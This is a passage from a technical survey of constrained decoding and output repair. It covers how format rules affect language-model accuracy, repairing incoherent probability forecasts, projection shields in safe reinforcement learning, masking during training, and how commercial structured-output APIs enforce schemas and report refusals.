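These methods all worked less well for writing. Lee and colleagues also had models write essays and other documents in LaTeX, and had a language model judge them. Qwen3 8B's quality score fell from 51.5 to 37.8 when it wrote LaTeX directly and to 45.4 when it reformatted a finished text. The judge gave similar scores after the researchers removed the markup, so the prose itself had become worse. Thinking didn't close the gap, probably because the model still has to write the whole document in the format.

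### Newer and larger models

Most of these results come from open models with at most 32 billion parameters. Lee and colleagues also tested four commercial models with thinking turned off. The table shows the change in accuracy from free text, in percentage points, averaged over the three reasoning benchmarks.

| Model | Free text | Format requested | Masked as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 61.9% | −5.2 | −8.0 |
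| GPT-5.4 nano | 70.8% | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6% | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9% | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

The three newer models lost no accuracy on average when the prompt asked for a format, and they gained on the logic puzzles. Their developers don't publish how they trained these models, so outsiders can't tell whether training on structured output made the difference. GPT-5.4 nano's low masked average comes from XML, Markdown and LaTeX. With JSON, it stayed within 2 points of its free-text score or beat it. Lee and colleagues suspect that its training on structured output covered only JSON. Newer models don't always handle formats better, since GPT-5.4 nano scored 29.5% on an XML prompt where the older GPT-5 nano scored 86.7%.

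All four are low-cost models, and current frontier models are considerably stronger. Frontier models also usually think before they answer, and the loss on reasoning tasks nearly disappeared when even small open models did so. It would be surprising if a JSON schema lowered frontier models' mathematics scores by tens of points. There is much less evidence on unusual formats and long documents. GPT-5 nano, the only commercial model in the LaTeX writing test, lost 4.8 points without thinking and 7.9 with it.

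## Experiments on making forecasts consistent

By the dominance theorem, projecting incoherent forecasts onto the coherent set always lowers their total squared error. The theorem leaves open how incoherent language models' forecasts are in practice, and whether repairing them improves the one forecast that somebody asked for.

### How incoherent the forecasts are

The earlier stock example comes from a test of 15 models on 100 stock-days (a stock-day is one stock on one date). The models saw the previous 60 daily returns and gave probabilities for 14 events involving the next daily return. They answered each question in a separate session, so they couldn't check one answer against another.

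Andrews and Sarkar show that their measure of incoherence, the guaranteed profit per unit staked, is also the distance from the forecasts to the nearest coherent set. If the profit is 0.05, at least one forecast has to move by 5 percentage points to make them coherent, and none has to move further. The average profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from August 2025, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Newer and stronger models, including Claude Fable 5, fell in between.

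Accuracy varied much less, with Brier scores from 0.197 to 0.216. The two rankings still agreed closely (rank correlation 0.91). Profit clearly separated 101 of the 105 pairs of models, while the Brier score separated only 32. Some models may have seen the outcomes in training, which could distort their Brier scores but doesn't invalidate the profit measure.

Incoherence also depends on how the questions are asked. With GPT-OSS-120B, irrelevant notes from the user raised it by as much as tenfold. The largest increases came from a gut feeling that "the probability is around 70%" and a remark about feeling optimistic, but even a mention of morning coffee had an effect. A relevant news headline also raised incoherence. Averaging five runs barely reduced it, because 95% of the answers were identical in every run. Asking about all 14 events in one query removed nearly all the incoherence, although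 a model that sees every question can make its answers consistent without making any of them more accurate.

Sums are the easiest rule to satisfy. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested seven recent models on a harder one, the law of total probability. The models gave each probability in a separate call. In one item, a newspaper reports that a textile plant won't close. The newspaper is a careful source with probability 0.258. The plant closes with probability 0.114 if the newspaper is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so the overall probability of closure has to be 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

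GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were the most consistent, with direct answers that differed from their weighted averages by 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points on average. Claude Haiku 5.5's gap, measured in log-odds, was more than four times GPT-6.1 Sol's. Every model's probabilities for the possible explanations typically summed to within 0.02 of 1, so a monitor that checked only sums would have missed most of the inconsistency.

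Potash also asked some questions in three wordings. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, but GLM's gap mostly changed with the wording, so averaging several answers should shrink it. Much more of Gemini's gap stayed the same across wordings. Longer reasoning on the same question made no detectable difference for any model.

Good calibration, meaning that stated confidence matches how often the model is right, doesn't make forecasts consistent. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) found that models gave lower confidence to the logically easier of two questions 31% of the time. Common methods of improving calibration left these inconsistencies unchanged.

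### Repairing one rule at a time

An early attempt at repair had mixed results. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models, now old, followed ten rules of probability. The simplest rules require the probabilities of an event and its negation to sum to 1, and a question and its paraphrase to get the same answer. A conditional rule requires the probability of A times the probability of B given A to equal the probability of both A and B. On questions from forecasting sites, o1-mini broke the negation rule 58% of the time, counting only violations at least as bad as giving an event 0.5 and its negation 0.6.

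The researchers then built a forecaster that repairs its own answers. It takes a question, generates related ones, gets a forecast for each from GPT-4o mini and adjusts the forecasts to make them consistent. It returns only the repaired answer to the original question. Answers to different questions can still conflict, because each is repaired using its own set of related questions. The researchers therefore also tried repeating the process.

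| Rule used for the repair | Brier score | Negation violation | Conditional violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.185 | 0.036 | 0.062 |
| Negation, one round | 0.204 | 0.012 | 0.085 |
| Negation, four rounds | 0.201 | 0.004 | 0.131 |
| Paraphrase, four rounds | 0.175 | 0.024 | 0.071 |
| Negation and paraphrase, four rounds | 0.202 | 0.003 | 0.077 |
| Total probability, one round | 0.172 | 0.030 | 0.049 |

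Repairing forecasts to satisfy the negation rule nearly eliminated violations of that rule, but it made the forecasts less accurate and more than doubled violations of the conditional rule. Repairing forecasts to agree across paraphrases improved accuracy, probably because it amounts to averaging several answers to the same question. Paleka and colleagues conclude that their repairs did not reliably improve accuracy.

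The dominance theorem doesn't rule out the losses. The repair uses the distance that matches the logarithmic score, so the theorem guarantees nothing about the Brier score. The guarantee also covers the original and generated questions together, while the table's Brier scores cover only the originals.

### Projection compared with other repairs

Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) give the most complete comparison in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*. They used ForecastBench, a benchmark of yes/no questions about future events. The test set had 243 questions from prediction markets and 1,344 built from data sources such as economic statistics, all released between May 10 and July 5, 2026. They gave the two groups equal weight in the results. The forecaster was GPT-5.1 with a web search limited to pages published before each question's release.

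For each question, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote related ones: its negation, sometimes a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen, and a chain of events in which each implies the next. For example, a candidate who wins by at least 5% also wins by at least 1%. Groups averaged about seven questions. A second model checked the relationships, and a manual review of 150 approved cases found no mistakes.

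GPT-5.1 forecast each question separately. Yuan and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to revise the forecasts after reading the whole group, including GPT-5.1's reasoning. The training penalized squared error on the original questions, inconsistency within the group and distance from the first forecasts about equally. The table shows the percentage change from the unrepaired forecasts, so negative numbers are improvements. "Sums" covers negations and sets of alternatives, and "order" covers the chains.

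| Method | Brier score | Violations: sums | Violations: order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | −9.32 | −86.12 | −82.52 |
| Same, without the consistency penalty | −9.69 | −51.68 | −37.38 |
| Same, with ten runs of one question instead of related questions | −8.88 | −57.75 | −49.78 |
| Same, without GPT-5.1's reasoning | −2.67 | −81.72 | −79.37 |
| GPT-5.1 in place of the trained model | −5.83 | −18.26 | −2.16 |
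| Average of ten runs | −6.57 | −41.54 | −53.45 |
| Projection (squared distance) | −2.79 | −100 | −100 |
| Shrinking forecasts toward the group average | −0.88 | −2.83 | −23.65 |
| Pushing forecasts away from 50% | +1.68 | +27.80 | +5.31 |
| GPT-5.1 told to satisfy the rules, without the reasoning | +3.98 | −100 | −100 |

Projection, which needs no training, removed every measured violation and lowered the Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1474. Averaging ten runs of the forecaster improved accuracy more than twice as much. The trained model scored 0.1375, a statistically significant improvement over projection but not over the ten-run average (p = 0.21).

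Consistency seems to have contributed little to the trained model's accuracy. Removing the consistency penalty marginally improved the Brier score, and removing the related questions made it only slightly worse. Removing the reasoning eliminated most of the gain. A projection uses only the two conflicting numbers and returns a compromise between them, whereas a model that reads the reasoning may be able to distinguish a forecast based on recent polls from a guess. The penalty is still useful for anyone who needs consistent forecasts, because it removed most of the remaining violations without measurably reducing accuracy.

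GPT-5.1 has since fallen well behind the leading models. If newer forecasters are as consistent as the best two in Potash's test, projection will have less to correct and will probably help less.

### When projection makes an answer worse

Yuan and colleagues warn that projection can reduce accuracy, although it helped in their experiment. The warning is based on an invented example in an appendix. A forecaster gives a candidate a 0.40 chance of winning by at least 1% and a 0.50 chance of winning by at least 5%, which is inconsistent. Projection moves both to 0.45. If the true probabilities are 0.50 and 0.40, both forecasts improve. If they are 0.40 and 0.30, the first forecast was exactly right and projection makes it less accurate.

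Even in the second case, the total squared distance from the true probabilities falls from 0.040 to 0.025. Only the forecast for the first question gets worse, which matters if that is the question someone asked. On ForecastBench, the projection adjusts about seven forecasts per group, but the Brier score counts only the original one, so the theorem allows the score to get worse while the group as a whole gets better.

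The published averages suggest that this happens with negations. GPT-5.1's Brier score was 0.1517 on the original questions and 0.1765 on their negations. A perfectly consistent forecaster would score the same on both, so the model was worse at the negated form. Projecting a question and its negation replaces the original forecast $p$ with the average of $p$ and $1 - q$, where $q$ is the forecast for the negation. The squared error of an average of two forecasts is their mean squared error minus a quarter of the squared gap between them. The mean squared gap was 0.0468, so the repaired forecasts would score

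$$\frac{0.1517 + 0.1765}{2} - \frac{0.0468}{4} \approx 0.1524.$$

This is a large improvement for the negations and a slight loss for the originals. The result fits the losses Paleka and colleagues saw when they repaired negations, and it suggests that the gain from the full projection came from the other related questions. Giving the original forecast more weight would limit the loss, but the right weight depends on how reliable the model is on each kind of question.

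### Inconsistency as a warning sign

Inconsistency can reveal a bad forecast before anyone knows the outcome. The correlation of 0.91 across models helps in choosing a model, but not in deciding which of its answers to distrust. Potash provides evidence about single answers. In all seven models, larger gaps between the direct answer and the weighted average tended to come with larger errors, with rank correlations from 0.40 to 0.62. Answers with a gap above 0.5 in log-odds had 2.2 to 4.8 times the average error of answers with a gap of at most 0.1.

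This link is partly arithmetic, since two answers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. A large gap is still a useful warning, but a small gap is weaker evidence of accuracy because both answers can be wrong in the same way. Large gaps also rarely appear for the best models. Out of 130 cases, GPT-6.1 Sol had two and Claude Opus 5.5 had four.

The choice of rule also matters. Among the forecasters that Paleka and colleagues compared, violations of the conditional rule had a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier score on questions from forecasting sites. For the negation rule on questions drawn from news articles, the correlation was −0.36, so the more consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

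Projection sets all these gaps to zero, which also removes the warning. In the ForecastBench comparison, projection and GPT-5.1's own attempt to satisfy the rules both ended with no violations, but one improved the Brier score and the other made it worse. Checking only the repaired forecasts for consistency could not show which method had helped. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster can even pass the negation, paraphrase and total-probability checks by answering 50% to every question.

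Consistency that arises from better forecasting is more informative. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, cites work in which training a model on the outcomes of its forecasts reduced its consistency violations, although the training didn't target them. Andrews also proposes penalizing incoherence during training, but only alongside other signals.

A repair can also use inconsistency as a warning that an answer may be wrong. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, ask a model separately how confident it is in its answer and in several rival answers it generated. A model that doesn't know when an actor was born might give 60% to 1980 and 60% to 1990. On trivia questions, the total confidence across rivals was higher on average when the model's answer was wrong. Their method divides each confidence by this total, so each 60%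 becomes 50%, and a model that accepts many rival answers ends up with low confidence in each.

The method divides only if the total exceeds 1, so this step cannot raise confidence, unlike the renormalization of the masked refusal in the introduction. The full method also counts how often the model repeats an answer when sampled again. Compared with the best alternative, it reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy by 0.077 on one set of trivia questions and 0.092 on a harder set.

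As with masking, the repair removes the warning unless someone logs the total before dividing. The log takes little storage, but producing it takes extra queries. Potash's check needs five calls for a single forecast with two possible explanations, and it doesn't show which number to correct. When the gap was large, the weighted average was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini 3.8 Flash but only 28% of the time for Claude Haiku 5.5.

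## Experiments on training with the repair step in place

Repairing a model's outputs after training doesn't change the model. If the repair runs during training, however, the model learns from the corrected versions of its mistakes and can become very good at producing raw outputs that work only after repair.

### Action aliasing

Suppose a robot has two motors, and a command is safe if both torques are between −1 and 1. On a chart with one torque on each axis, the safe commands form a square. Projection moves the commands (1.3, 0.4), (2, 0.4) and (5, 0.4) straight left to (1, 0.4), on the square's right edge. Every command directly to the right of that point therefore produces the same motion and earns the same reward. Projection merges even more commands at the corner (1, 1), because every command with both torques above 1 lands there.

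This is the action aliasing described earlier, and the picture shows that it removes information only in the direction perpendicular to the edge. The commands (1.3, 0.4) and (1.3, 0.5) are projected to different points on the edge, so a learner can still find the best point along it. With any convex safe set, unsafe actions become indistinguishable when they share the same nearest safe point.

### Shielding the environment or the policy

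*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, by Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, compares two places to put the projection. Both designs use an actor-critic algorithm, which updates the policy toward actions with higher value estimates from the critic.

- In the environment design, the projection is part of the world. If the policy outputs (5, 0.4), the critic learns the value of (5, 0.4), and the learning algorithm needs no changes.
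- In the policy design, the projection is the last layer of the policy. The critic learns the value of (1, 0.4), and training has to differentiate through the projection.

Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable value is the same in both, using essentially the argument that Oh and colleagues use for perfect filters.

As with perfect filters, a policy that is optimal with its shield may be unsafe without it. If (1, 0.4) is the best safe command, a policy that outputs (5, 0.4) is also optimal in the environment design, because the shield changes that output to (1, 0.4).

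The designs learn differently if the policy is deterministic, which means it always picks the same action in the same state. In the environment design, the policy follows the slope of the critic's estimate at the raw action. An accurate critic gives (1.3, 0.4) and (5, 0.4) the same value, so the slope in that direction is zero and doesn't move the policy back toward the square.

In the policy design, the slope passes through the Jacobian of the projection, a matrix that shows how the repaired action moves when the raw action moves. At (1.3, 0.4) it is

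$$\nabla \Phi = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The zero in the top left means a small change in the first torque has no effect on the repaired command. The matrix is rank-deficient, so it erases at least one direction of the update. Beyond the corner, every entry is zero, so the policy gets no update at all.

Both designs lose the same information, but the loss should do more damage in the policy design. In the other design, the critic's approximation errors can leave some slope where a perfect critic would be flat. In the policy design, the projection's Jacobian removes the gradient in that direction however accurate the critic is.

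The difference disappears for algorithms such as A2C, which samples actions at random and uses a critic that estimates the value of states instead of actions. Its updates make a raw action more or less likely according to the rewards that followed, without differentiating through the projection. Markgraf and colleagues prove that, for such algorithms, the two designs produce identical policies at every training step if they start from the same parameters.

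### Penalizing corrections

The usual remedy in the environment design is to subtract a penalty from the reward that grows with the size of the correction:

$$h = w\,\lVert u - \Phi(u) \rVert^2.$$

Here $u$ is the raw action, $\Phi(u)$ is the repaired action and $w$ is a weight. With $w = 1$, the penalty is 0.09 for the command (1.3, 0.4) and 16 for (5, 0.4), so the learner can distinguish them again.

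For a deterministic policy, this penalty need not reduce reward. Replacing every raw action with its repaired version leaves the robot's behavior unchanged and brings the penalty to zero. A policy that is optimal under the penalty therefore never triggers the shield and earns as much as the best policy trained without the penalty. But if a policy draws its actions at random and aims at the boundary, some of them fall outside, so the penalty pushes the policy inward even when the best action is on the boundary.

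When the projection is part of the policy, a reward penalty doesn't fix the training problem, because the projection's Jacobian still removes the gradient in the direction of the correction. Developers instead add the squared correction directly to the policy's loss. This pulls raw actions to the boundary of the safe set but no further, and it ignores how an action affects later corrections. Markgraf and colleagues propose a second critic that predicts total future penalties from the raw action. Its gradient doesn't pass through the projection, so it can also move the policy into the interior of the safe set.

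They tested these methods on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, stabilizing a quadrotor, steering a point around three obstacles, and running a battery and heat pump in a building. They trained each setting seven times and evaluated each run on ten random seeds. The table shows results for TD3, an algorithm with a deterministic policy. Each cell gives the average return (closer to zero is better), followed by the average number of corrections during testing. For methods with a weight, the table shows the results for whichever of four weights gave the best return.

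| Task | Environment | Environment, penalty | Policy | Policy, added loss | Policy, penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 / 0.01 | −13.2 / 0.03 | −10.5 / 4 | −8.1 / 1 | −7.5 / 17 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 / 194 | −42.8 / 46 | −66.3 / 200 | −49.3 / 193 | −44.3 / 135 |
| Obstacles | −34.2 / 84 | −32.7 / 80 | −51.3 / 82 | −26.1 / 44 | −31.0 / 43 |
| Building | −16.1 / 17 | −18.7 / 3 | −26.5 / 23 | −13.6 / 16 | −12.6 / 12 |

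Without any remedy, the policy design did worse on every task except the pendulum, as the theory predicts, and several of its runs failed to converge. With one of the two remedies, it matched or beat the penalized environment design on all four tasks. But differentiating through the projection made training take roughly 3 to 12 times as long. That is a lot of extra training time for gains that are often small compared with the spread between test episodes.

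On the quadrotor, the correction counts for the unpenalized policies level off at about 200, which is apparently the length of an episode. So these policies were proposing unsafe actions at nearly every step, and the shield was controlling much of the flight. Penalties greatly reduced the number of corrections in the environment design, while the added loss in the policy design improved the return but barely changed the number of corrections.

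The weight needs care. On the pendulum, the largest penalty lowered TD3's return from −11.5 to −45.5, although the policy had needed almost no corrections to begin with. With A2C, a penalty transformed the same task, cutting corrections from 170 to 0.5 and improving the return from −177 to −25. But in the obstacle task, a weight of 1 *raised* A2C's corrections from 57 to 100 and lowered its return from −19 to −50. The best route there passes close to the obstacles, so the penalty conflicts with the task. Markgraf and colleagues mention this conflict but don't explain why the corrections increased. A developer who adds a penalty should still count the corrections. (One set of A2C results, for the added loss on the building task, matches the TD3 figures digit for digit, so it is probably a copying error.)

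### Shifting the work onto the repair

The quadrotor policies relied on their shield because nothing in the reward discouraged it. Neural networks that propose engineering designs can become reliant in a similar way. The standard training method runs several repair steps on each proposed design $\hat y$, reaches a repaired design $\tilde y$, and differentiates through all of the steps. Aebersold and colleagues write its loss as

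$$f(\tilde y) + w_d \lVert \hat y - \tilde y \rVert^2 + w_c \lVert c(\tilde y) \rVert^2,$$

where $f$ is the cost of the design and $c$ measures how far it breaks the constraints. As the introduction described, the last term nearly vanishes when the repair works, so the repair ends up doing most of the work of satisfying the constraints.

The remedy is to take a single repair step during training, without differentiating through it. The loss uses the cost and violations of the raw design, and the repair step only sets the loss weights. If a constraint is still violated by more than the tolerance after the step, its weight rises; otherwise it falls. With the default settings, a remaining violation of at least ten times the tolerance adds 0.01 to the weight at each update, and one of a tenth of the tolerance subtracts 0.01. Training therefore puts the most weight on the constraints that are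 hardest to repair. A second weight, on the distance the step moves the design, is adjusted in the same way. After training, the full repair runs for up to ten steps.

On a power-grid benchmark, this method trained in 3 hours 50 minutes, while DC3, an earlier repair-based method developed for that kind of problem, took 9 hours 52 minutes. This method's largest constraint violation was also smaller, at 0.0015 against 0.0053 for DC3. On two tasks whose constraints take a lot of computation to evaluate, designing aircraft and planning city blocks to account for wind, the methods that differentiate through several repair steps ran out of memory.

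The most informative test switched off both adaptive weights. The average violation in the raw designs rose from 0.06 to 1.19, and the worst gap to the best possible cost rose from 0.08 to 0.93. Yet about 99% of the repaired designs still satisfied the constraints, compared with 100% before. Checking only the validity of the repaired designs would barely have revealed how much worse the network's raw designs had become.

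With the weights on, the network relies less on the repair but still needs it, because a raw violation of 0.06 is well above the tolerances of 0.001 or 0.0001 that these benchmarks typically use.

The opposite approach is to train without the repair and add it at the end. Aebersold and colleagues tried this with a network trained on adaptive penalties. On six synthetic problems where the lowest possible cost was zero, essentially all of the repaired designs were valid, but the average cost was 3.32, compared with 0.01 for their own method. The repair moved designs to the nearest valid point, which was often a bad one, and the network had not learned to account for this.

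They also found the same erased direction that affects the policy design for robots. When they measured the cost after the repair step and differentiated through it, the gradient on a toy problem shrank by about four orders of magnitude and training stalled near its starting point. Their solution was to use the raw cost. Switching to the repaired cost halfway through did no harm, because the raw designs were nearly valid by then. A robot can't always use the raw cost, because that requires a score for invalid proposals. A simulator can provide one, but a real robot would have to carry out the unsafe action to get it.

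### Keeping or removing the filter

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, accept the policy's reliance on the repair step and make use of it. In their touchdown game, two four-legged robots start at opposite ends of a small field, and each tries to reach the other's end first. A robot loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. The researchers first trained a safety filter against an opponent that tries to cause these failures. They then trained the playing policy with the filter in place and kept it in deployment.

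For comparison, they trained policies in four other ways without the filter and tested each with and without it at deployment. The table gives percentages, with arrows showing the effect of adding the filter. "Safe" is the share of games without a safety violation. In the second game, one robot attacks and the other defends.

| Training method | Touchdown: wins | Touchdown: safe | Attack and defense: wins | Attack and defense: safe |
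|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter in training and deployment | 76.5 | 90.0 | 77.5 | 87.9 |
| Violation ends the episode | 56.0 → 51.3 | 84.2 → 87.6 | 68.1 → 46.0 | 69.7 → 69.1 |
| Fixed penalty | 52.8 → 53.5 | 75.9 → 89.2 | 51.4 → 41.6 | 68.9 → 76.6 |
| Limit on expected violations | 37.6 → 40.5 | 65.3 → 84.3 | 22.3 → 30.6 | 46.9 → 71.4 |
| Adaptive penalty | 37.2 → 44.6 | 69.1 → 91.5 | 63.0 → 49.5 | 67.6 → 75.7 |

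In the touchdown game, adding the filter late made every policy safer, by up to 22.4 points, and changed win rates by no more than 7.4 points. It was more harmful in attack and defense, where the previously strongest of the four policies lost 22 points. Wu and colleagues blame a problem Oh and colleagues had noted, that policies given the filter late keep triggering it. Repairing engineering designs late failed in much the same way, producing valid but poor results.

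The policy trained with the filter also did well against a human opponent. In ten trials in each role, it scored in 70% of its attacks and lasted until time ran out in 70% of its defenses. The best of the other methods, tested without the filter, had success rates of 50% and 60%, though ten trials are too few to separate 70% from 60%.

These results show that a policy should train with the filter it will have in deployment. They don't show what happens if someone then removes the filter, because Wu and colleagues never ran their own policy without it. An agent that has learned an optimal policy may still need its shield, since (5, 0.4) can be as good as (1, 0.4) while the shield is on. The earlier idea that a developer can discard the shield at that point is much more reasonable if training penalized corrections, because a deterministic policy that is optimal under that penalty never triggers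 the shield.

Real training stops short of the optimum, but the number of corrections indirectly tests whether the shield could be removed. A shield affects only the actions it corrects, so an episode without corrections would have gone the same way without it. In the building task of Markgraf and colleagues, TD3 in the environment design needed no corrections in any test episode once the penalty weight reached 1, but its average return had fallen from −16.1 to −23.1. On the quadrotor, the best penalized policy still needed 46 corrections, so without the shield it would probably have left the safe region early in the episode. Even a count of zero covers only the tested situations, which is an argument for keeping an idle shield as a monitor.

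Shields that mask unsafe actions before the policy chooses leave no unsafe proposals to count. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* compares agents trained with and without such a mask on a grid where slippery tiles can carry the agent into lava. The masked agents earned a high reward early, with few falls. The unmasked agents reached a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training. The mask stayed on in these runs, so they don't show whether the masked agents had learned to avoid lava without it, and the mathematics of masking gives a reason to doubt that they had.

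### What a mask leaves untrained

A network gives each option a score, and the probabilities are computed from the scores. After masking and renormalization, the probabilities no longer depend on the scores of the forbidden options, so training on the masked probabilities does not directly raise or lower those scores.

In the refusal example from the introduction, masking raised the probability of "yes" from 0.06 to 0.75 by removing a refusal with a probability of 0.92. Suppose "yes" is correct and training adjusts the scores until the masked probability of "yes" is 0.99, leaving the score for refusing unchanged. Without the mask, the probability of "yes" would then be 0.27 and the probability of a refusal 0.73. In a real network the options share parameters, so the refusal score could drift, but the objective doesn't constrain that drift.

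Training on the raw probabilities avoids this, since "yes" can gain probability only if the other options lose it. But it makes the trainer's probabilities differ from the sampler's. GRPO and PPO weight each sampled token by its probability under the policy being trained divided by its probability under the policy that produced the sample. If the sampler used a mask and the trainer doesn't, this ratio starts at the feasible mass instead of 1. In the refusal example it starts at 0.08, so a rewarded answer has only 8% of its proper influence, and the usual clipping of extreme ratios removes a penalized answer's influence entirely.

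Ordinary text generation can have the same problem, because many systems drop the least likely tokens before sampling. If they keep 95% of the probability at each step, the ratio is a harmless 0.95 per token, but the product over 100 tokens is about 0.006. Developers can remove the mismatch by storing each mask and applying it to the trained policy. The ratio then starts at 1, but the dropped tokens get no direct training.

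*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a report on an open language model, describes a different safeguard for GRPO. It excludes an answer from the training loss if the answer did worse than its group's average and the current policy has moved too far from the one that sampled it. The comparison uses the probabilities that the text-generating software returned. If those were computed with a mask applied, bad answers with a low feasible mass would tend to look too far from the current policy and be excluded, so the model would learn little from the mistakes that the mask had helped to cause.

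### Reinforcement learning under a grammar

*GrammarRL* trains language models to write better text within a grammar, without using correct answers. It addresses cases where the mask removes a model's most likely words and the most likely remaining word leads to a poor output. In one illustration, a model is about to write "great" or "huge", but the grammar forbids both. The model picks "real" instead and ends up with "real disaster", although "major success" was also valid.

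For each input, the method samples three outputs under the mask and adds a fourth from beam search, which keeps several partial texts and returns the most probable complete one. A frozen copy of the original model scores each output on how probable it is given the input and how well the input can be recovered from it. Training raises the probability of outputs that score better than the others in their group. Unlike GRPO, the method doesn't divide the score differences by the group's standard deviation.

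The mask applies only to sampling. Both the scores and the training loss use raw probabilities, because masked ones hide a low feasible mass. From the formula for masked texts, the gradient of the raw log probability splits into two parts:

$$\nabla \log p(y) = \nabla \log q(y) + \sum_t \nabla \log \alpha_t(y).$$

The first part changes how the model distributes probability among valid texts. The second changes the feasible mass, so the model can also learn to assign more probability to valid tokens without relying on the mask.

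The second part has a gap, however, because the rewards don't train the model to produce tokens that the grammar forces on every output. Each output's score counts relative to the average of the other three, so the relative scores in a group sum to zero. If all four outputs begin with the same opening brace, their effects on the model's probability of producing that brace cancel. A model that rarely opened with a brace before training may therefore still not do so afterward.

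The researchers trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on three tasks: translating English into written sign-language glosses, classifying scientific abstracts, and listing the people, places and organizations in a text. The scores run from 0 to 1, and every column uses the mask.

| Task | Size | Before training | After training | Before training, with beam search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
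| Glosses | 1B | 0.342 | 0.570 | 0.390 |
| | 3B | 0.628 | 0.686 | 0.663 |
| | 8B | 0.611 | 0.754 | 0.632 |
| Abstracts | 1B | 0.384 | 0.394 | 0.385 |
| | 3B | 0.442 | 0.492 | 0.457 |
| | 8B | 0.478 | 0.560 | 0.512 |
| Names | 1B | 0.435 | 0.578 | 0.590 |
| | 3B | 0.681 | 0.812 | 0.819 |
| | 8B | 0.752 | 0.787 | 0.857 |

Training improved all nine results, by 9.8 points on average on a 100-point scale. Beam search on the untrained model was still better at listing names, but it takes about three times as much generation per answer. Each model was trained only once per setting, so the size of the gains is less certain than their direction.

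Both scores were necessary. Rewarding only the probability of the output favors generic text, and rewarding only the recovery of the input favors other shortcuts. With the recovery score alone, the 8B model's result on names fell from 0.752 to 0.597. All of these outputs were valid, so a validity check would not have detected the drop.

The researchers also compared the trained 1B model with methods that correct masking's bias during generation. These methods require about ten times as much generation per answer. On glosses, the best of them scored 0.346, against 0.554 for the trained model in the same comparison. On abstracts, the best scored 0.442 and the trained model 0.400. Training is most useful when a developer uses one grammar many times, since changing the grammar requires training again.

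## Deployed systems and what repair shows or hides

Most developers who rely on constrained decoding send a prompt and a schema to a hosted model rather than training one under a mask. The provider does the masking on its own servers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all offer this as "structured outputs". The developer gets back text and a few status fields, so many failures are visible only if a field records them and someone reads it.

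### Which rules the products enforce

Besides setting the shape of an output, a schema can limit a number to a range or require a string to match a pattern, such as three letters followed by four digits. None of the three companies enforces the whole JSON Schema standard, and they treat unsupported rules differently.

OpenAI's *Structured outputs* lists number ranges, string patterns and array lengths among the supported rules, except for models that a customer has fine-tuned. A schema with an unsupported rule produces an error.

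Anthropic's *Structured outputs* describes a narrower set, without number ranges or string lengths. A developer who sends such a rule directly gets an error, but most of Anthropic's libraries rewrite the schema first. For a field with a minimum of 100, they send a plain integer field and add the note `{minimum: 100}` to its description. The model receives the note, but the decoder doesn't enforce it. Some library functions then check the answer against the original schema, but one TypeScript function doesn't, so an answer of 40 would pass without an error. The Java library rejects the rule before sending anything.

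Google Cloud's *Structured output* lists number ranges but not patterns among the rules supported by Google Cloud, which ignores any rule it doesn't support. A developer who asks for three letters and four digits may get some other string, with no warning. These lists also change. Google's *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* announced support for number ranges and self-referencing schemas in November 2025.

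| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number range | Enforced | Not enforced by the decoder | Supported |
| String pattern | Enforced | Simple patterns only | Ignored |
| Unsupported rule | Error | Error, or a note in the description | Ignored |
| Safety refusal | Separate "refusal" field | Stop reason "refusal" | Finish reason such as "SAFETY" |
| Out of tokens | Marked incomplete | Stop reason "max_tokens" | Finish reason "MAX_TOKENS" |

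An output can break even a supported rule. Anthropic warns that a label may come back with different capitalization, with no error and no special stop reason. For example, if the schema allows only "Conversation topic 3", the output may contain "Conversation Topic 3". A program that compares labels exactly would treat this as an unknown label.

Sometimes the whole schema has no effect. In October 2025, users reported in *Structured output not working via the OpenAI compatible layer*, a thread on Google's developer forum, that Gemini's output didn't follow their schemas when they called it through an interface built for OpenAI's request format. The same schema worked through Google's own interface. The faulty responses still listed "stop" as the reason for ending, the same value as in a normal response. A strict parser would catch the error immediately, but one that accepts plain text as the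 answer would hide it.

Turning the feature on can also change the prompt. Anthropic adds a system prompt that explains the format, and Google's models use the names and descriptions of the fields. The no-harm theorem assumes a fixed prompt, so it doesn't rule out a loss of accuracy when the feature is turned on in these products.

The order of the fields matters too, because a rationale can help an answer only if the model writes the rationale first. Anthropic's product writes required fields before optional ones, so an optional rationale comes after a required answer even if the schema lists it first. Google Cloud states that the output follows the order of the schema, but also that, outside the Python library, the order is alphabetical within the required and optional groups. The second rule would put "answer" before "rationale". Developers can avoid the ambiguity by setting the order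 explicitly.

Anthropic also warns that a field for step-by-step reasoning may trigger a refusal, and suggests asking for a short explanation instead. Anthropic's grammar doesn't apply to the model's separate thinking text, so the model can reason freely before it writes the JSON.

### Refusals and truncated answers

In the yes/no example from the introduction, the mask removed a refusal that had a probability of 0.92. OpenAI and Anthropic avoid this for safety refusals by letting those refusals break the schema. OpenAI puts the refusal in a separate field that software can check. Anthropic replaces the structured answer with the refusal message and sets the stop reason to "refusal".

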